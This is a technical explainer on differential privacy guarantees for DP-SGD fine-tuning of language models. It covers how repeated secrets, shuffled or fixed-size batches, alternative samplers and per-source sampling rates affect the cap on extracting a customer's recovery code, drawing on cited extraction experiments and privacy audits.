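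A minority of customers who repeat their codes can account for most of the company's total risk. If 1,000 customers each sent their own code once, an attacker with one guess per customer would recover at most about 0.007 codes on average, but that limit would rise to close to five codes if each customer sent the code in five tickets.

All these figures assume that the copies enter batches independently. If the copies always appear in the same batch, they shift the sum by kC at once. This case is harder and belongs with the discussion of related documents.

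### The exact limit for k copies

Che and colleagues calculate how much k copies of an example can change a model's behaviour under ε-DP with δ = 0. They take any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of the true next token, and measure memorization as the change in its average when the copies are added to the training data. For one copy, the largest possible change is tanh(ε/2). For k copies, replacing ε with kε gives an upper bound of tanh(kε/2), but no procedure reaches it when k is two or more.

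Their argument follows the same chain of datasets. One added copy can raise the probability b of an event to at most

min(e^ε·b, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − b)).

The exact limit comes from applying this map k times and choosing the starting point that gives the largest total rise:

- for even k: 1 − e^(−kε/2)
- for odd k: 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 and two copies, the limit is 0.632, compared with 0.762 from the simple formula. A program that counts the copies and publishes the count plus geometric noise reaches the limit exactly. Che and colleagues measured 0.631 in a simulation of such a program.

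The improvement matters for membership tests but does little for rare secrets. The largest rise comes from events that already had a moderate probability. An attacker whose chance starts at one in a million stays in the first branch of the map, where each copy can multiply that chance by the full e^ε, until it passes 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 2.1 that threshold is 11%, so the first six copies can each multiply the chance by 8.2, which brings the limit to 30%. The seventh copy falls in the slower branch and raises the limit to 91%.

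Repetition also changes how unpredictable a secret has to be. For m guesses and a target risk τ of at most one half, the sufficient min-entropy becomes

H∞ ≥ k·ε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ).

Each copy adds 1.44ε bits to the requirement, which in the example run is about three bits, slightly less than one random digit. For a target risk of one in 1,000 and a single guess, the requirement is 13.0 bits for one copy, 19.1 bits for three and 25.1 bits for five. A six-digit code has 19.9 bits, so it meets the requirement for up to three copies. The Gaussian approximation gives the same limit, with a cap of 0.02% at three copies and 0.12% at four.

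The entropy rule assumes δ = 0, which limits its use for repeated secrets. Under the generic conversion, the group δ at five copies is 0.5%, above the target risk, so no code is long enough to meet the target. The joint analysis avoids this problem and gives a cap of about 0.03% for a random eight-digit code with five copies, though the Gaussian formula is less reliable that far into the tail.

### How quickly repetition makes a secret extractable

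Noor and colleagues directly measured how the number of copies affects extraction. They planted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary examples, including each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The ordinary examples covered news classification, logical inference and a task in which the model lists the personal details in a passage. The researchers trained each model for three passes over the data and repeated every run with three random seeds. An attack succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

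The table shows the percentage of secrets that greedy decoding recovered at each copy count.

| Model and training | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no privacy | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, clipping only | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, no privacy | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
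| Gemma-3-1B, no privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B, no privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma-1B, clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |

Repeating each secret ten times exposes 88% of secrets in one model and none in another, so no copy count is safe for every model. VaultGemma resisted extraction longest as the number of copies grew. Its developers pretrained it with differential privacy, but that protection does not cover secrets added later, and 50 copies still exposed nearly half of them.

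The groups contained different secrets, so the 50-copy secrets could have been easier to recover. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at five copy counts. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Repetition therefore explains most of the trend.

Clipping alone delayed extraction in LLaMA and Gemma-2, made little difference in VaultGemma at 50 copies, and was associated with more extraction in Gemma-3. Clipping limits how much one row can change the weights, but the effects of 50 identical rows add up, and without noise nothing hides the total. Clipping without noise also provides no DP guarantee.

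Under DP-SGD at ε = 5, the 9,600 greedy trials mentioned earlier recovered nothing, and neither did ten random samples per secret. A broader audit at ε = 3, 5 and 8 also found no extraction at 1, 10 or 50 copies.

The noise made these models less accurate. On the logical-inference test, LLaMA dropped from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4% with DP-SGD, and Gemma-3 dropped from 78.3% to 58.0%. Gemma-2 and VaultGemma also lost accuracy, as reported earlier. News classification dropped by seven points in Gemma-2 and by 41 in VaultGemma. The models also became worse at listing personal details, scoring between 0.63 and 0.83, compared with at least 0.97 for the models trained with clipping alone. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from poorer learning.

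The broader audit weakens that explanation, because it used settings tuned for each model and lost less accuracy. Its Gemma-2-2B model at ε = 8 scored 79.6% on logical inference and 0.964 on personal details, compared with 87.2% and 0.995 without privacy. It still leaked none of the secrets that occurred 50 times, while the model trained without privacy leaked 97.5%.

The study covers only one fine-tuning method (LoRA) and two kinds of secret, and Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might recover secrets that theirs missed.

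### The duplication test on Pythia

The Pythia-410m runs by Che and colleagues, described in the previous section, also varied the number of copies of each canary. Without DP, the change in the model's score on a canary rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. The change at eight copies was about 90 times the largest change in any DP run.

Repetition also makes the guarantee harder to test. With eight copies, the exact limit on the change is already 0.98 at ε = 1. Only the run at ε = 0.05 had a limit low enough for a violation to be visible.

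### Zero extraction when the cap is close to 1

For a secret with a one-in-a-million baseline, the generic conversion at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001 allows a success rate of up to 2.4% with two copies and sets no limit with three. The absence of leaks at 50 copies is therefore an experimental finding about particular models and attacks, not a consequence of the guarantee. A better attack could overturn it without contradicting any theorem.

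The finding is also less precise than one might expect from 9,600 trials, because most of them involved secrets with few copies. At 50 copies there were 960 trials on 80 distinct secrets. Even if all 960 were independent, a true extraction rate of up to 0.3% would be consistent with no successes. Repeated trials on the same secret are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

A rough calculation suggests that noise alone does not explain the result. In three passes, a secret with 50 copies enters about 150 batches. If every copy pushed the weights in the same direction at full strength, the pushes would add up to 150C. Over about 3,900 steps, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 62σC. At σ = 1, the total push would be 2.4 times that standard deviation, which a well-informed observer of the weights could often detect. The actual pushes were probably much weaker,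 because gradients change direction during training and part of each gradient comes from the text around the secret.

Neither effect comes with a guarantee. Ganesh conjectures that for general neural networks, hiding the intermediate updates improves the formal group guarantee at most marginally. The company could reasonably take the experiments as evidence that ordinary prompting will not recover a code from ten tickets, but it could not present ε = 2.1 as the reason.

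### Near-duplicates

The group bound applies even when the copies are not identical. The shift from j records is at most jC whatever their text, because the length of a sum of clipped gradients never exceeds the sum of their lengths. Two tickets that state the same code in different words therefore count as two copies. Their gradients point in somewhat different directions, so the real signal is probably weaker than with exact copies, but the bound is the same. In the cap, k is the number of records that reveal something about the secret.

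Che and colleagues instead include related text in the attacker's prior, which can change the cap a great deal. Suppose three tickets contain the full code and a fourth mentions only its first three digits. If all four count as one group, the baseline stays at one in a million, and the Gaussian approximation gives a cap of about 0.12%. If the attacker is assumed to know the fourth ticket, the group shrinks to three but the baseline rises to one in 1,000, and the cap becomes about 3.4%. The smaller cap is valid only for an attacker who has never seen the fourth ticket.

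Both methods require the company to find the related tickets. A search for exact duplicates would miss a code written with spaces or a reply that quotes half of it. Whether removing duplicates can restore the cap depends on how many of these variants the company finds.

### Personal data spread over many records

Names, addresses and phone numbers are harder to count than codes because they occur in records that other people wrote. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 models fine-tuned on European court cases, Enron e-mails and reviews of healthcare providers. Their DP models had a record-level guarantee of ε = 8, with δ set to one divided by the number of records, which is larger than usually advised. The attacker knew nothing about the training data and had each model generate about four million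 tokens from an empty prompt. Software then picked out the personal details and compared them with those in the training data. Lukas and colleagues excluded details that the public model produced before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data (GPT-2 Large) | Share of personal details recovered, no DP | Share recovered, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron e-mails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

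DP reduced the leak on the court cases by a factor of nearly eight but didn't stop it. The recovered share under DP was about 3% for small, medium and large models, but without DP it rose from 9% to 23% with model size. Larger models usually memorize more, so the constant 3% may consist partly of common names and places that any model of court cases would produce. Excluding what the public model generates removes some of these but probably not all. Only about 3% of the personal details in the DP model's output were in its training data, so an attacker would also struggle to tell real details from invented ones.

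Lukas and colleagues found that details that occurred twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the output. DP lowered the rate of leakage by about a factor of ten. Noor and colleagues found a much steeper rise, with almost no extraction at one copy and nearly total extraction at 20 in some models. The difference may come from how the two studies measured leakage. Lukas and colleagues counted how often a detail appeared in randomly sampled text, which can grow smoothly with the detail's probability. Noor and colleagues used greedy decoding, which reveals a secret only once the model ranks each of its tokens first, so a gradual rise in probability can look like a sudden jump.

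A record-level guarantee does not directly limit what the model reveals about a person whose details appear in many records. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis discussed within a small group of contributors. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them wrote about it while the model still learns the diagnosis from the group.

The company faces the same problem when a customer's address appears in their own tickets, a neighbour's complaint and a technician's notes. A group guarantee would cover this if the company knew the largest number of records that mention any one person. Lukas and colleagues point out that group sizes are often unknown in advance, and that protecting the largest conceivable group would severely damage the model's usefulness. In the example run, if the company counts five records when there are actually ten, the cap on a six-digit code rises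 from 0.5% to roughly 25%.

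## Does the cap survive shuffled or fixed-size batches?

The caps so far assume that each ticket enters each batch by its own coin flip (Poisson sampling). Ordinary training software instead shuffles the tickets and splits them into batches of equal size. A company that trains this way but calculates ε for Poisson sampling can report a figure that is far too low. If the example run shuffles the tickets once and keeps that order for all ten passes over the data, the cap on the six-digit code rises from about seven in a million to 5.6%. Other ways of forming batches are almost as convenient as shuffling and keep the cap near its original value.

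### How a data loader deals out examples

A data loader is the part of a training program that hands batches to the model. A typical loader shuffles the 100,000 tickets, splits them into 100 batches of 1,000, and works through them all. Each full pass is called an epoch, and the loader either reshuffles the tickets for the next epoch or reuses the old order. The 1,000 steps of the example run make ten epochs, so every ticket is used exactly ten times. Under Poisson sampling, a ticket is used ten times only on average, and it has a 37% chance of being left out of any given epoch.

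Engineers shuffle the data because fetching a new random subset at every step is slow when they do not fit in memory, and because much machine-learning hardware and software needs batches of constant size.

The usual accountants add up the losses of separate steps, which requires the steps to be independent. Under shuffling they are not, because a ticket in the third batch cannot be in any other batch of that epoch. Equal batch sizes cause a worse problem, because the ticket takes up one of the 1,000 places in its batch. Its position therefore determines which batch has only 999 other tickets, and the observer can see the effect of those other tickets too.

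Fixed batch sizes also rule out comparing datasets that differ by one added or removed record, because the data would no longer divide evenly into batches. Researchers instead replace the record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. For Poisson sampling, this comparison gives the same guarantee as adding or removing the record.

### How equal batches reveal the ticket's place

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found a dataset on which shuffling gives little protection. Suppose the gradients of all the other tickets have full length and point in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the ticket with the code. Measured along that ticket's gradient, in units of the clipping norm and before noise is added, a batch of b other tickets sums to −b. The batch containing the ticket with the code sums to −b + 2, because that ticket contributes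 +1 instead of −1. If a blank replaces the ticket, the batch sums to −b + 1.

After adding b to every sum, the observer has one noisy number per batch. Each is centred on 0 except one, which is centred on 2 if the target example is present and on 1 if a blank takes its place. That batch stands out either way when the noise is small, so hiding its position gives little protection. Under Poisson sampling, the target example does not displace other examples, and a blank has no effect on any sum.

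A simple test for the observer is to check whether the largest number exceeds a threshold h. With T batches in one epoch, the probability of a "yes" is

- ticket blank: 1 − Φ((h − 1)/σ)·Φ(h/σ)^(T−1)
- ticket present: 1 − Φ((h − 2)/σ)·Φ(h/σ)^(T−1)

Any such test gives a lower bound on the privacy loss. For one epoch of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues calculated an ε below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.994 for shuffling. Keeping the data in a fixed, known order gives 10.997, so shuffling added almost no privacy. At σ = 1.3, ε was below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

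They also prove that shuffling never gives worse privacy than a fixed order, so the company still has a valid but weak guarantee. Poisson sampling can be worse than a fixed order. Its δ is higher at large enough values of ε because coin flips can put one ticket into many batches.

### What the gap does to the cap

For a random six-digit code, ε = 1.96 and δ = 10⁻⁶ give a cap of about 8.1 in a million. The same formula with ε = 10.994 gives 6.0%. This overstates the increase in risk, because a single (ε, δ) pair gives a looser bound than the full trade-off curve.

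The curve itself gives a tighter cap. With a fixed order and one epoch, the ticket takes part in one ordinary Gaussian step with μ = 1/σ = 2, so the cap is Φ(−4.75 + 2), or 0.295%. This cap also holds for shuffling. For a lower bound, setting h so that the observer's test has a one-in-a-million false-positive rate gives a true-positive rate of 0.28%. The best possible cap for shuffled batches therefore lies between 0.28% and 0.295%, about 350 times the Poisson figure. For a four-digit code, it lies between 3.5% and 4.3%, compared with 0.07% under Poisson sampling.

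More epochs make the problem worse. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bound to several epochs. If the loader keeps one order for E epochs, the special batch is the same each time, and the noise effectively shrinks from σ to σ/√E. For the example run, the threshold test shows that the cap cannot be below 5.6%. That equals the cap for an observer who knows which ten batches held the ticket, so the single shuffle gives no amplification for this code.

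Reshuffling before each epoch helps, but nobody knows exactly how much. After one epoch of the example run, with 100 batches and σ = 1, the cap must already be at least 66 in a million. The fixed-order bound of 5.6% still holds over all ten epochs. The same paper also found that published upper bounds for shuffling were no better than the fixed-order guarantee in many settings.

The same weakness appears when every step draws a fresh random batch of exactly 1,000 tickets, because the ticket again takes another's place. Lebeda and colleagues analysed this case.

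### Audits of shuffled training

A lower bound built on an artificial dataset doesn't show how much real training leaks. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested this with increasingly strong audits. For each epoch, the attacker computes the likelihood of the observed updates with the ticket present and with it blank, averaging over all the batches the ticket could have been in. It then multiplies the ratios of these two likelihoods across epochs.

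They first audited a simplified version of DP-SGD that sums fixed numbers instead of gradients, using 101 settings from published work on private models. About two-thirds of the settings showed a substantial gap between the ε calculated for Poisson sampling and the measured lower bound. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset, with δ = 0.00001. The first two rows use settings from image classifiers, and the others use settings from language models.

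| Dataset | σ | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These results show that the claimed guarantees do not hold for shuffled batches at those settings. The audit did not test the published language models themselves, so the results do not establish that anyone could extract text from them.

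The attacks on real training are more informative about actual leakage. The researchers trained a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1 and let the attacker insert one opposing gradient into each batch. The measured ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 images, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could choose only the target's own gradient and the rest came from ordinary images, the measured ε stayed below the claimed value in every setting.

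A company's ordinary tickets will not all push the model in the opposite direction to one customer's ticket, so a stranger using the chatbot probably gains little from the shuffle. But the cap is valuable because it holds whatever the other tickets contain, and the company loses that guarantee under shuffling.

### Poisson sampling with a size limit

One remedy is to sample by coin flips and make the result fit a fixed size. Chua and colleagues call this truncated Poisson sampling. It works as follows:

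1. Choose a maximum batch size B, somewhat above the expected size.
2. Draw each batch by coin flips as usual.
3. If more than B tickets come up, keep B of them and drop the rest.
4. If fewer come up, fill the empty places with blanks that have zero weight.

The procedure differs from true Poisson sampling only when a batch overflows. If the overflow probability for one batch is Ψ, the ordinary Poisson guarantee holds with an extra δ of at most T·(1 + e^ε)·Ψ. In the example run, batch sizes vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31. With B = 1,250, the extra δ is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, less than 1/500 of the original 10⁻⁶, so the cap on the code barely changes. At this B, a fifth of the places in each batch are blank on average.

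When the data is too large for memory, the paper's method generates the batches in advance on many machines. One stage assigns each example its batch numbers, and another gathers the examples for each batch. A collection of 100,000 tickets usually fits in memory, so the company can flip the coins without these stages.

They compared the samplers by training models to predict clicks on 46 million online advertising records. With equal noise, truncated Poisson batches and shuffled batches gave private models that performed about equally well. At low ε, shuffling did worse once it had to use the larger noise that its lower bound requires. At high ε it did slightly better, because Poisson sampling needs more noise there. Without privacy, Poisson batches gave worse models, probably because each epoch misses more than a third of the examples.

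### Balls-and-bins sampling

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) assigns each example independently to one of an epoch's T batches at random, so each example appears exactly once per epoch but batch sizes vary. A programmer can implement this with an existing shuffled loader by cutting the shuffled list into batches whose sizes are drawn from the right binomial distributions.

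Because the tickets choose independently, the positions of the others reveal nothing about ours. The worst case is then exactly known. The observer sees T noisy numbers that all centre on 0 if the ticket is blank, while one of them, at a random position, centres on 1 if it is present. With r(z) = exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)) as before, the evidence is

ratio = (r(z₁) + r(z₂) + … + r(z_T))/T.

The logarithm of an average does not split into a sum over the steps, so the standard accountants do not apply. The researchers therefore estimate δ by simulation. They draw many lists of T numbers with the ticket present, compute the loss of each list, put the losses into the usual formula for δ, and add a margin for sampling error.

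They prove that balls-and-bins sampling is never less private than shuffling, and that it is more private than Poisson sampling at large ε but not at every ε. In most of the settings they plotted, even the upper end of the simulated range for the balls-and-bins δ was below the Poisson value. The exceptions came where the Poisson δ was below 10⁻⁷, because simulation is imprecise for such rare events.

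At σ = 0.5 with 10,000 batches, the threshold test gives a cap of about 7.5 in a million for the six-digit code, compared with at least 2,800 in a million for shuffling. The example is used exactly once in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether placing it in a batch displaces other examples.

### Random allocation

A run with several epochs can also assign each ticket to k of the T steps at random, regardless of epoch. Researchers call this random allocation or balanced iteration subsampling. In the example run, each ticket would be used in exactly 10 of the 1,000 steps.

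*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) compares samplers that choose each example's steps independently of the other examples and have the same average number of appearances per example. It proves that random allocation gives the most privacy among them in the limits of very small and very large noise.

With very small noise, the observer can practically see which m steps included the ticket, and the privacy loss is close to m/(2σ²), plus smaller terms. Under Poisson sampling m varies, and in the example run a ticket has about a 0.3% chance of being in 20 or more batches instead of the expected 10. Those cases produce the largest losses, so they drive δ. Fixing m at k removes them. Among schemes that fix m, having more possible patterns helps. Choosing 10 of 1,000 steps allows about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns, while choosing one step in each of ten epochs allows 10²⁰.

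When the noise is very large, the privacy loss depends mainly on the chance that a ticket enters each step. That chance is the same under Poisson sampling and random allocation, so the two methods become almost equally private.

Between the limits, the comparison rests on calculation. The ratio for random allocation is an average over every possible set of k steps, which is far too many to list. Dong and Özgür compute it one step at a time, because at any point it matters only how many of the ticket's appearances are still to come. Writing F(t, j) for the total over all ways to place j appearances in steps t to T,

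F(t, j) = F(t + 1, j) + r(z_t)·F(t + 1, j − 1).

The example run then needs about 10,000 small operations for each simulated list.

Across more than 60 settings from published work, random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. The largest saving was at ε = 8 with 3 appearances in 176 steps, where σ fell from 0.560 to 0.506. In a setting with the same k and T as the example run, with ε = 1.26 and δ = 0.00001, σ fell from 1.22 to 1.18, or about 3%. An older Rényi calculation for random allocation gave σ = 2.09, which would have made the scheme look much worse than Poisson sampling.

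Simulation has a drawback for rare secrets because the number of samples it needs grows in inverse proportion to δ. In *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026) point out that certifying a δ of 10⁻⁸ takes 100,000 times as many samples as certifying 10⁻³. The result also holds only with high probability, unless the company adds the chance of error to δ or changes the training procedure. They offer deterministic bounds instead, including for methods that correlate the noise across steps so that part of it later cancels. Their Rényi bounds are loose at small ε, so they add a separate calculation to tighten the bounds there.

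They study a version of balls-and-bins that reuses the same batches in every epoch. This reuse matters a lot for a code. The table compares the options for the example run.

| How the program forms batches | Cap on the six-digit code |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling, with or without a limit of 1,250 | 7 to 9 in a million |
| Each ticket joins exactly 10 of the 1,000 steps | probably no higher than Poisson |
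| Balls-and-bins, same batches in all ten epochs | about 0.7% |
| Shuffled again before each epoch | between 66 in a million and 5.6% |
| Shuffled once, same order in all ten epochs | 5.6% |

The second row is an inference from Dong and Özgür's small noise saving at the same k and T. The 0.7% comes from the threshold test. Reusing the bins puts the evidence from ten appearances in the same place, so the observer has to search only 100 possible patterns.

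### Limits on how far sampling can help

van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derived a formula for the case where each example joins one step per epoch. For one epoch it guarantees that the trade-off curve lies at most a fixed distance δ below the line for random guessing, 1 − x. The guarantee applies only if σ is at least √(3/ln M), where M is the number of batches per epoch.

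This guarantee is more useful for ordinary membership tests than for rare codes. With σ = 1, reducing δ to 0.01 takes about 1.14 million batches, or about 430,000 with a sharper version of the formula. The resulting extraction cap is κ + 0.01, so the cap for a six-digit code with a one-in-a-million baseline is about 1%.

Their result for many epochs is more encouraging. If the program draws a fresh allocation for each epoch, the curve approaches the same Gaussian limit as Poisson sampling, again μ ≈ 0.41 in the example run. They do not know how fast it converges, so the company cannot base a stated guarantee on that limit.

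A companion paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), shows that none of these samplers gives strong privacy when the noise is too low. For one shuffled epoch of M batches, if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the trade-off curve lies far from random guessing. With 10,000 batches the threshold is about 0.23, and below it an observer can test for the ticket with false-positive and false-negative rates both at about 27%. The same threshold applies to random allocation with one step per epoch and, up to a constant factor, to Poisson sampling.

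The threshold falls very slowly as the number of batches grows, so splitting the data into more batches is a poor substitute for adding noise. At σ = 0.2 and 10,000 batches, the cap on extracting the six-digit code is about 9% even with balls-and-bins sampling. The cap can also be much higher than under Poisson sampling when the noise is well above the threshold. For the shuffled run at σ = 0.5, it is 350 times the Poisson figure.

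Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that an observer sees every update. However, hiding the updates does not avoid the limit in general. Chua and colleagues cite a proof by Annamalai that, for losses as irregular as those of neural networks, the final model's worst-case guarantee under Poisson sampling is no better than that of the full sequence of updates.

### What the software does

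In 2024, Chua and colleagues found that most implementations of DP-SGD used some form of shuffling. They discussed the open-source libraries TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and Opacus, which works with PyTorch. Opacus was a rare exception because it offered Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy's function for calculating ε displayed a reminder that the result assumed Poisson sampling, but it did not change how the data loader formed batches.

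Code outside the privacy library can also introduce a mismatch. The language-model settings in the audit table come from a project whose paper did not mention shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues discovered the shuffling by reading the project's code, which used PyTorch's standard data loader.

Some loaders shuffle less thoroughly than users expect. With a large dataset, they may mix only the examples in a small buffer, so an example near the start of the file always lands in an early batch. The auditors tested a simplified version on 10,000 records, with noise set for a claimed ε of 0.1. Shuffling within blocks of 1,000 raised the measured ε from 0.09 to 0.29, and forming batches before shuffling their order raised it to 1.00. In public code for ordinary, non-private training, the auditors found about 290 files that batched before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffled first.

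The company can check whether its run used Poisson sampling by counting the tickets in each batch, excluding blanks. Under Poisson sampling, the counts in the example run should mostly fall between about 940 and 1,060. If every batch has exactly 1,000, the loader is using fixed-size batches and ε = 2.1 does not apply.

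## What changes when batches come from several sources or from related documents?

The cap of about seven in a million on the chance of extracting the recovery code holds only if each record enters a batch by its own coin flip, with the 1% probability the accountant assumes. Loaders that mix several collections usually sample them at different rates, and loaders that keep the pieces of a document together use one flip for all of them. In the example run, either practice can raise the cap to about half a percent. Related records also reveal facts about one another, which no sampling scheme can prevent.

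### Each source has its own rate

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 records are clinical notes from the company's insurance desk and the rest are support tickets. The company cares most about the notes, so it sets its loader to draw about 100 notes and 900 tickets for each batch of 1,000. Dividing the batch size by the size of the whole dataset gives the usual sampling rate, q = 0.01. But the rate for a note is 100/2,000, or 0.05, so each note enters about 50 of the 1,000 batches instead of 10.

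At that rate, the Gaussian formula gives μ = 0.05 × √(1,000 × 1.718), or about 2.07. The cap on the chance of guessing a six-digit code in a note is then Φ(−4.75 + 2.07), or about 0.4%. The note's ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 12, while the pooled calculation gives 2.1. Tickets are sampled at a rate of 900/98,000, slightly below 0.01, and their cap is about six in a million. If every record held its own code and the attacker had one guess for each, the expected number of recovered codes would be at most about 7 for the notes and 0.6 for the tickets, although the notes make up only 2% of the data.

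The engineer can run the accountant once per source, using that source's rate and the shared σ and T. This is valid because the analysis of a step holds the sampling outcomes of all other records fixed, so their rates don't affect the calculation. The one-step amplification rule also uses each record's own rate. If a single step has ε = 5 without sampling, the rule lowers this to 2.12 for a note and 0.86 for a ticket. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) adds that the rule gives a smaller δ for adding a record than for removing one.

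*Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling*, an early working paper by Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020), calls this guarantee stratified differential privacy. Adding or removing a record from source s changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(ε_s), where ε_s is the privacy parameter for that source. If a record from one source is replaced with a record from another, the exponent is at most the sum of the two sources' values. The company could therefore publish an ε of about 12 for notes and about 2 for tickets, but the guarantee against someone trying to work out whether a customer's record was a note or a ticket would be weaker, with an ε of about 14.

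Adding enough noise to protect the notes as well as the tickets would take a σ of about 3.9 for the whole run, which would make the model much harder to train. Lowering the notes' sampling rate would interfere less with training. With 20 notes per batch, a note has the same rate as any other record and the same cap of seven in a million. The company could also keep 100 notes per batch and clip each note's gradient to C/5. Together the notes could then push the sum as far as 20 notes clipped to C, but μ would be about 0.32 and the cap about five in a million. In both cases the notes influence the model less than the company wanted, because the guarantee limits how strongly a few records can influence it.

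Documents can also be weighted by repeating them in the training data. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for VaultGemma, the language model it pretrained with DP. Google sampled documents from many collections according to a weight for each collection, so some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times, though the number was below three for most collections. Every sequence in the mixture then had the same chance of entering a batch. The stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and it treats repeated sequences as separate privacy units.

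Copying a record and raising its sampling rate have nearly the same effect on privacy. In the example run, five copies of a note at rate 0.01 give a cap of about 0.5%, compared with 0.4% for one copy at rate 0.05. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the generic group conversion turns VaultGemma's ε of 2 into 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, that conversion sets no limit for a six-digit code. A joint analysis of the copies would give a tighter bound, but Sinha and colleagues report only the guarantee for one sequence. They also tested for memorization by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing the next 50, and found none.

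### Weights chosen from the private data

Per-source accounting treats the sampling rates as constants, but many teams tune them, for example by giving more weight to the source on which the model does worst. Removing one record can then change the sampling rate of every record in a source, which affects all later steps.

*Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) analyses the simplest case. An analyst samples m records from one dataset but m + Δ from its neighbour, then publishes the sample size with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. This is ε-private for the records in the sample, but the privacy loss between the two full datasets is Δ·ε, which is worse than no sampling whenever Δ is above 1.

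Statisticians use rules that behave this way. For example, Neyman allocation gives larger quotas to groups that are large or whose values vary a lot. Bun and colleagues applied it to simulated data on businesses in 12 size classes, with a total sample of 10,000. Changing one business moved the quota for the top class from 225 to 244 and shifted most of the others by between one and four. The quotas changed by 37 in total, so an analysis designed to detect the difference could have a privacy loss of 37 times its nominal ε.

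In DP-SGD, a much smaller change can matter. Suppose removing one ticket moves the notes' rate from 5% to 5.01%, which adds 0.2 notes to the average batch. If all the notes' gradients point the same way, the noisy sum shifts by 0.2C at each step. The sum has a standard deviation of about 9.8C because of the added noise and the random number of notes in a batch. Over 1,000 steps, the shift amounts to a μ of about 0.65, which the usual accountant omits. This is more than the μ of 0.41 from the ticket's own participation in training.

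Rounding can cause the same trouble. A company that samples a tenth of each group and rounds to the nearest whole number draws one record from a group of 14 and two from a group of 15, so the size of the sample reveals whether the fifteenth person is there. Bun and colleagues propose rounding at random instead, so that a target of 1.4 becomes 2 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. For a sampling fraction r, groups of at least 1/r records and an analysis that is ε-private on the sample, they prove a guarantee of

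ln(1 + 2r(e^(2ε) − 1)) + ln(1 + r(e^(2ε) − 1)),

which is about 6rε when ε is small. At r = 0.01 and ε = 1 this gives 0.18. Plain sampling gives 0.017, so part of the benefit survives. The theorem covers a single analysis with pure ε-DP. A loader that puts exactly 100 notes into every batch still has the displacement problem of fixed-size batches, now within a pool of only 2,000.

A company can avoid all this by fixing the weights before it looks at the private records. If it wants the data to inform the weights, it has to learn them privately. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, do this for the weights of public pretraining collections:

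1. Split the private data into two parts with no records in common.
2. Train a small proxy model on each public collection.
3. On the first part, learn how to weight the proxies' predictions, using clipped and noisy gradients.
4. Pretrain on public data in those proportions, then fine-tune with DP on the second part.

Each private record affects only one of the two private stages, so the whole pipeline's ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum. There are few weights to learn, so the noise does little harm. On the Enron e-mails, the learned mixture lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to 16% relative to the baseline mixtures, even though fine-tuning used less data.

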